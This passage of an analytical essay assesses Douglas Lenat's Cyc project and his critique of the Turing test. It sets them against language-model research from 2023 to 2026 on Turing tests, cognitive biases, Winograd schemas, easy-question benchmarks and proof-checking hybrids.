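| 2023 | tens of millions | 2,000 person-years |

The counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps because Lenat was counting different things. Cyc apparently grew by more than half between 2017 and February 2018, and another slide in the 2018 talk gives 21 million. The pace is also surprising. Lenat said that somewhat more than half the work went into entering knowledge. If that was 1,000 of the 2,000 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year, the staff entered about 12 statements an hour. Lenat and Marcus say that people checked each one by hand for truth, generality and context,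 so many must have been simple.

A single general rule can spare Cyc from storing millions of facts about pairs of animals. Cyc assumes that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other, so it can infer that no moose is a mouse. Lenat liked to say that Cyc could answer trillions of trillions of questions in this way. That is probably true, but one of his examples is how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had, so the total is a poor measure of Cyc's usefulness.

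The other problem was speed. A general theorem prover is far too slow for a language as rich as Cyc's, so the team wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One of them stores the results of chains of "is located in" statements in advance, and can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. The general prover was meant to be a last resort, but Lenat wrote in a footnote to the 2023 paper that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row and that his team had turned it off about ten years earlier. In his 2018 talk, he had still presented it as one of the 1,100, to be used only when necessary. Without the prover, Cyc has had no general method to fall back on when none of its special ones applies, although Lenat defined understanding by what a theorem prover could do with a program's representation.

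Fridman told Lenat that other AI researchers spoke of Cyc as a beautiful dream that "never really materialized". Lenat answered that his company kept a low profile and stayed away from papers and conferences, so people judged it by decades-old articles or by hearsay. He wasn't much concerned about his colleagues' opinions. Five years earlier nearly all of the company's money had come from the government, but now nearly all of it came from businesses that used Cyc, such as hospital chains and energy companies.

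Paying customers are evidence that Cyc does something useful, but they are weaker evidence for Lenat's theory, because each application also includes a lot of specialist knowledge, as the expert systems of the 1980s did. Lenat's figure of 1,800 general assertions per medical query suggests that Cyc was at least using its common-sense knowledge. A good test would be to remove that knowledge and see how much worse the answers get. Outsiders can't tell how much it contributes because Cyc lacks public tests, even though Lenat's own principles included testing a growing AI "experimentally" and on real problems.

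Lenat released part of Cyc publicly as OpenCyc. It contained simple relations between concepts but left out most of the rules of thumb. He hoped researchers would see what was missing and ask for the rest, but they made do with the free part. He also said he offered research partners the whole knowledge base and working copies of the programs, though very little of the source code, so secrecy doesn't entirely explain the shortage of outside results.

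Lenat called Cyc "more or less done" in 2018 and said it was "nearing completion" around 2019. In 2021 he thought it knew enough to start learning the rest by reading and asking questions. He added that the rest might be the final 2% or the final 99%, a range so wide that his claim is hard to test.

### Joining the two halves

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models rather than replacing the models. They admitted that Cyc often knew too little and reasoned too slowly, and that it was worse at English than ChatGPT. In the hybrid, Cyc would check a model's claims and supply the reasons and sources behind the model's answers. It would also draw further conclusions from a conversation and write out millions or billions of obvious truths for training future models. The language model would draft new statements for Cyc.

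Their best evidence came from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, which paired Cyc with statistics rather than a language model. Hospital databases link mutations in patients' DNA to diseases, but many of the links are coincidences. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain a link, for instance from a mutation through an altered protein to early osteoporosis. One such chain implied that the patients should also have slightly higher blood levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. Lenat said that nobody should trust the chain on its own, and the separate prediction makes the method convincing. When Cyc finds no chain, the result is harder to interpret, because the link may be a coincidence or Cyc may be missing some biology.

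Most of the hybrid depends on translating between English and Cyc's logical language. Around 2019 Lenat said that his staff sometimes had to put questions into logic by hand, because Cyc could not read unrestricted English. In the 2023 paper, GPT-3's translation of a question asking "you" about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts. They also suggested having Cyc translate its own statements into English, which it did passably, and using the pairs to correct the language model. That seems a sensible way to get training data, but in 2023 it was still a plan.

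## His claims and the language models, 2023 to 2026

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after the date on his last paper. Language models have improved greatly since then, and by 2025 a machine could pass the Turing test. Several experiments from this period bear on his claims, though few of the researchers who ran them seem to have had him in mind.

### GPT-4.5 plays an introvert

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They ran 1,023 of these games. Since the judge must pick one of the two, a perfect imitation would be chosen as the person half the time.

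| Machine | Told to play a persona? | Judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The persona was a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models still had instructions to pass as human, but they lost most of their games. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge of the world in both conditions, so the 37-point difference must come from its manner. This is good evidence for Lenat's view that the test rewards human quirks. The quirks were mostly matters of tone, though, and GPT-4.5 did not have to be taught to make arithmetic mistakes such as forgetting a borrowed ten in subtraction.

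Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like feelings, opinions and humour in half of them. They explained their verdicts mostly by citing style and the flow of the conversation, and less often knowledge or reasoning. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference to how well people judged.

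Later results are more mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to give the machine away. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which met the researchers' preregistered criterion for a pass. With so few games, this result would be unsurprising even if judges could spot the machine 60% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews a much larger game, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. When it was a bot, players identified it 60% of the time.

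Machines do far worse at passing for human when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the most convincing system for a person 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real people. This also fits Lenat's complaint, because the voice that reveals a machine is a poor guide to what it knows.

Gary Marcus, Lenat's last co-author, was unimpressed by GPT-4.5's win. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he called the test a measure of human gullibility and saw GPT-4.5's persona, a slangy introvert, as a trick much like the 13-year-old boy played by the chatbot Eugene Goostman. He also wrote that ChatGPT without a persona had lost to ELIZA, but this is true only of the older GPT-4o, which lost by two percentage points. His better objection is that fooling people for a few minutes is different from fooling a trained judge for hours, and results from five-minute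 chats can't rebut it.

Rapaport defends Turing but agrees with some of Lenat's critique. He distinguishes credulous judges, who chat and take the replies at face value, from incredulous ones, who know what they are looking for and probe for it. In his view, language models have passed with the first kind of judge but not the second. When he once searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary confused him with another man of the same name and described the actor as also being a professor of science and technology policy.

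Such cases worry Rapaport because anyone who accepts an AI summary is acting as a judge, often without realising it. But he thinks whether a model passes a Turing test is irrelevant to the problem of people taking its answers at face value. Marcus also thinks passing hardly matters. Neither treats it as proof of intelligence, and Lenat would have agreed with them on that.

### Wrong in the wrong way

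Lenat expected a clever judge to catch a capable machine by its lack of translogical behaviour, the predictable illogical judgements that most people make. He was imagining a program that reasons correctly unless someone builds the mistakes in. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), language models pick up human biases from the human-written text they learn from, and training on human ratings then strengthens these biases because the raters share them. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found several human-like errors in GPT-3.

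Newer models are stranger. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions. The versions differed only in something that should not affect the answer. For example, one might mention an irrelevant number, to test for anchoring, which is the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. The models chose from a scale of n options, and Kraishan scored the shift between the two versions:

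s = k × (average answer in the biased version − average answer in the plain version) / (n − 1)

Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually move. If the average answer on a seven-point scale rises from 3.0 to 4.2, and people usually move upwards too, s is 0.2.

Across 12,350 calls to the models, only one of the six biases, anchoring, ran in the same direction as in people, and it was strong. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in all seven models. With five questions per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options sound like gains or losses. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases. Telling the models to restate the numbers before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions, which is promising but could be due to chance.

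A reversed bias is still a bias because the answer depends on something irrelevant. These models are neither the rational machine Lenat had pictured nor the one that copies human errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) cites earlier work in which many wrong answers also came from mistakes unlike people's, such as correct reasoning followed by the wrong conclusion. A judge could still use questions like Lenat's, but should look for odd mistakes as well as suspiciously good answers.

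Anyone who does want the human mistakes can now get many of them cheaply. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor. They called the result Centaur and tested it on people whose choices it had not seen:

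| Model | Average negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column is e raised to the negative of the value in the middle column. Centaur was also much better at predicting human choices than those of an artificial agent, and its uncertainty about a choice correlated with how long people took to make it. Lenat's objection that building in human error wastes effort is weaker when the work takes only five days. He could still ask what the result is for, and psychology is one reasonable use.

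Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that Centaur understands its tasks. When they altered or removed the instructions in four of them, Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. An outside expert told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that this shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the wider project, since Centaur still did best with the original instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects instead that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. That objection matters to psychologists, but Liu and Ding's result matters more to a Turing test judge, who sees only the replies and can invent a new task at any moment.

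### Stolen lunches and big trophies

Lenat's pair of sentences about Fred, Sam and the stolen lunch is a Winograd schema, a form named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where "it" is the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed in 2011 that a set of these schemas could replace the Turing test. He thought a program would need to know about trophies and suitcases to answer correctly, because the grammar is the same in both versions and adopting a persona doesn't help.

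For a few years this looked like strong support for Lenat. The first contest, in 2016, offered $25,000 for a score of at least 90%. The winning program scored 58%. Guessing would have scored about 45%, because some questions had more than two possible answers. The program was already a hybrid of sorts, since it combined a neural network with existing collections of common-sense facts.

Language models then overtook such systems without a hand-built knowledge base. By 2019, a model that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained on thousands of similar puzzles scored 90% on the standard set of 273 questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 88% in 2020 without any training on the puzzles themselves. Both models got their basic training by predicting missing or following words in ordinary text. These results suggest that such text contains enough common sense for a model to solve most of these puzzles,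 although Lenat had argued that people leave common sense out of what they write.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus and two of the challenge's original designers, accepted that machines had beaten the challenge but not that they had acquired common sense. Critics can fairly complain that they changed their minds about the test only after machines passed it, but there was also specific evidence that the scores were too generous. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both halves of a pair right. A program that always picks the first name gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. Under this rule, and without special training on such puzzles, the models they tried did about as well as chance.

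That criticism was fair for the models of 2021, but it is weaker against a model that scores 90% on single sentences. Such a model must get both sentences right in at least 80% of the pairs, because each wrong answer affects only one pair. The remaining dispute is partly over what counts as understanding. Lenat's own standard requires something a theorem prover can use, so no score on these puzzles could satisfy it. His claim that people must first enter the knowledge by hand was easier to test, and it proved false for this kind of sentence.

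### Counting coffee mugs

If language models now handle the sentences that Lenat thought would defeat them, it makes sense to test them for brittleness on other tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

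Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system, which is close to what Lenat meant by brittleness. The researchers then grouped the questions into families of four close variants, which is a good way to test whether a model has learned a skill or only happens to answer one version correctly.

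The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. The top score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest score among the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison, which includes some small, fast models, was 18.6%.

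Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues chose them partly because models had failed on them. The figures therefore do not estimate how often a good model gets an ordinary easy question wrong. But the consistent score matters to someone who gives a model a simple job to repeat all day.

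Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. This is a difficulty for Lenat's argument, because knowing that hot coffee steams doesn't help a model that can't see which mugs are steaming, and Cyc wouldn't help it either. Only 4 of the 136 families are about common sense and basic physics, and 2 are about cause and effect, perhaps because the models rarely failed such questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

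Other visual failures are closer to the kind Lenat had in mind. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. In another picture, horses are pulling a plough, and all three models described the chains as slack each time. The models may have misread the pictures, or failed to connect the visual details with how ploughs work.

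Elorian is an AI company that picked these examples to make a point, so they don't show how common such failures are. But they illustrate why consistency alone isn't enough. Asking again can help a user catch an erratic model, but not one that gives the same wrong answer three times.

### Guessing and checking

Lenat and Marcus proposed a hybrid in which a language model would make suggestions and Cyc would check them. Similar systems have since worked very well, mostly without Cyc's kind of knowledge.

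The clearest successes are in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a formalisation of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a widely used proof checker.

A proof checker rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Checking is fairly mechanical, while finding the steps can take great ingenuity. Cyc's general theorem prover had to search for the steps itself, which made it far too slow. A language model can propose likely steps, and it doesn't matter much if some of them are nonsense, because the checker will reject them.

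So Lenat was right that logic could make a language model's output trustworthy. But the proof checker doesn't need knowledge of the everyday world, which was supposed to be Cyc's great contribution. It needs a precise statement of what to prove, and its guarantee covers only that statement. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size doesn't establish what happens with larger inputs, or whether the program does what its users want. Nobody can state precisely enough when a proud father smiles, so a proof about Jack would be only as good as the rules about happiness someone had written.

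Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, stay closer to Lenat's original plan. They think Cyc is too closed and too complicated, and propose the open-source logic system s(CASP) instead. It uses a small number of general mechanisms and can handle rules with exceptions, such as these two:

- X flies if X is a bird and there is no proof that X is abnormal.
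- X is abnormal if X is a penguin.

To find out whether a bird called Tweety flies, s(CASP) works backwards from the question. It finds that Tweety is a bird, then tries to prove that Tweety is abnormal. That proof would require a fact that Tweety is a penguin, and s(CASP) has none, so it concludes that Tweety flies. For a penguin called Pengu, the rule that penguins are abnormal applies, and the argument that Pengu flies fails. s(CASP) needs another rule to prove that Pengu can't fly, because failing to prove something doesn't prove the opposite. The steps also serve as the explanation that Lenat wanted. Related programs can learn such rules and exceptions from examples, which would save some of the manual work that went into Cyc.

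Tudor and colleagues argue that s(CASP) supports all 16 of Lenat and Marcus's requirements and two others, contradiction detection and reasoning about alternative worlds. As evidence, they cite applications including a medical adviser on heart failure and a robot-like agent in a simulated home. They explain the requirements and give examples, but they don't use a common test that would allow a comparison with language models or Cyc. Their argument that s(CASP) can reason by analogy rests partly on the successes of older logic programs, which they think it could match.

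Their chatbots already use a language model to translate between English and logic, a step that Lenat and Marcus had left mostly as a plan. If a user mentions *Titanic*, one chatbot can move on to *Catch Me If You Can* because a rule connects films that share an actor. The language model can also supply connections, for instance that *Titanic* and a Batman film both have a hero who sacrifices himself for others. Lenat had wanted people to write down such knowledge first so that a program could later learn from text, whereas this chatbot gets some of it from a model that has already learned from text.
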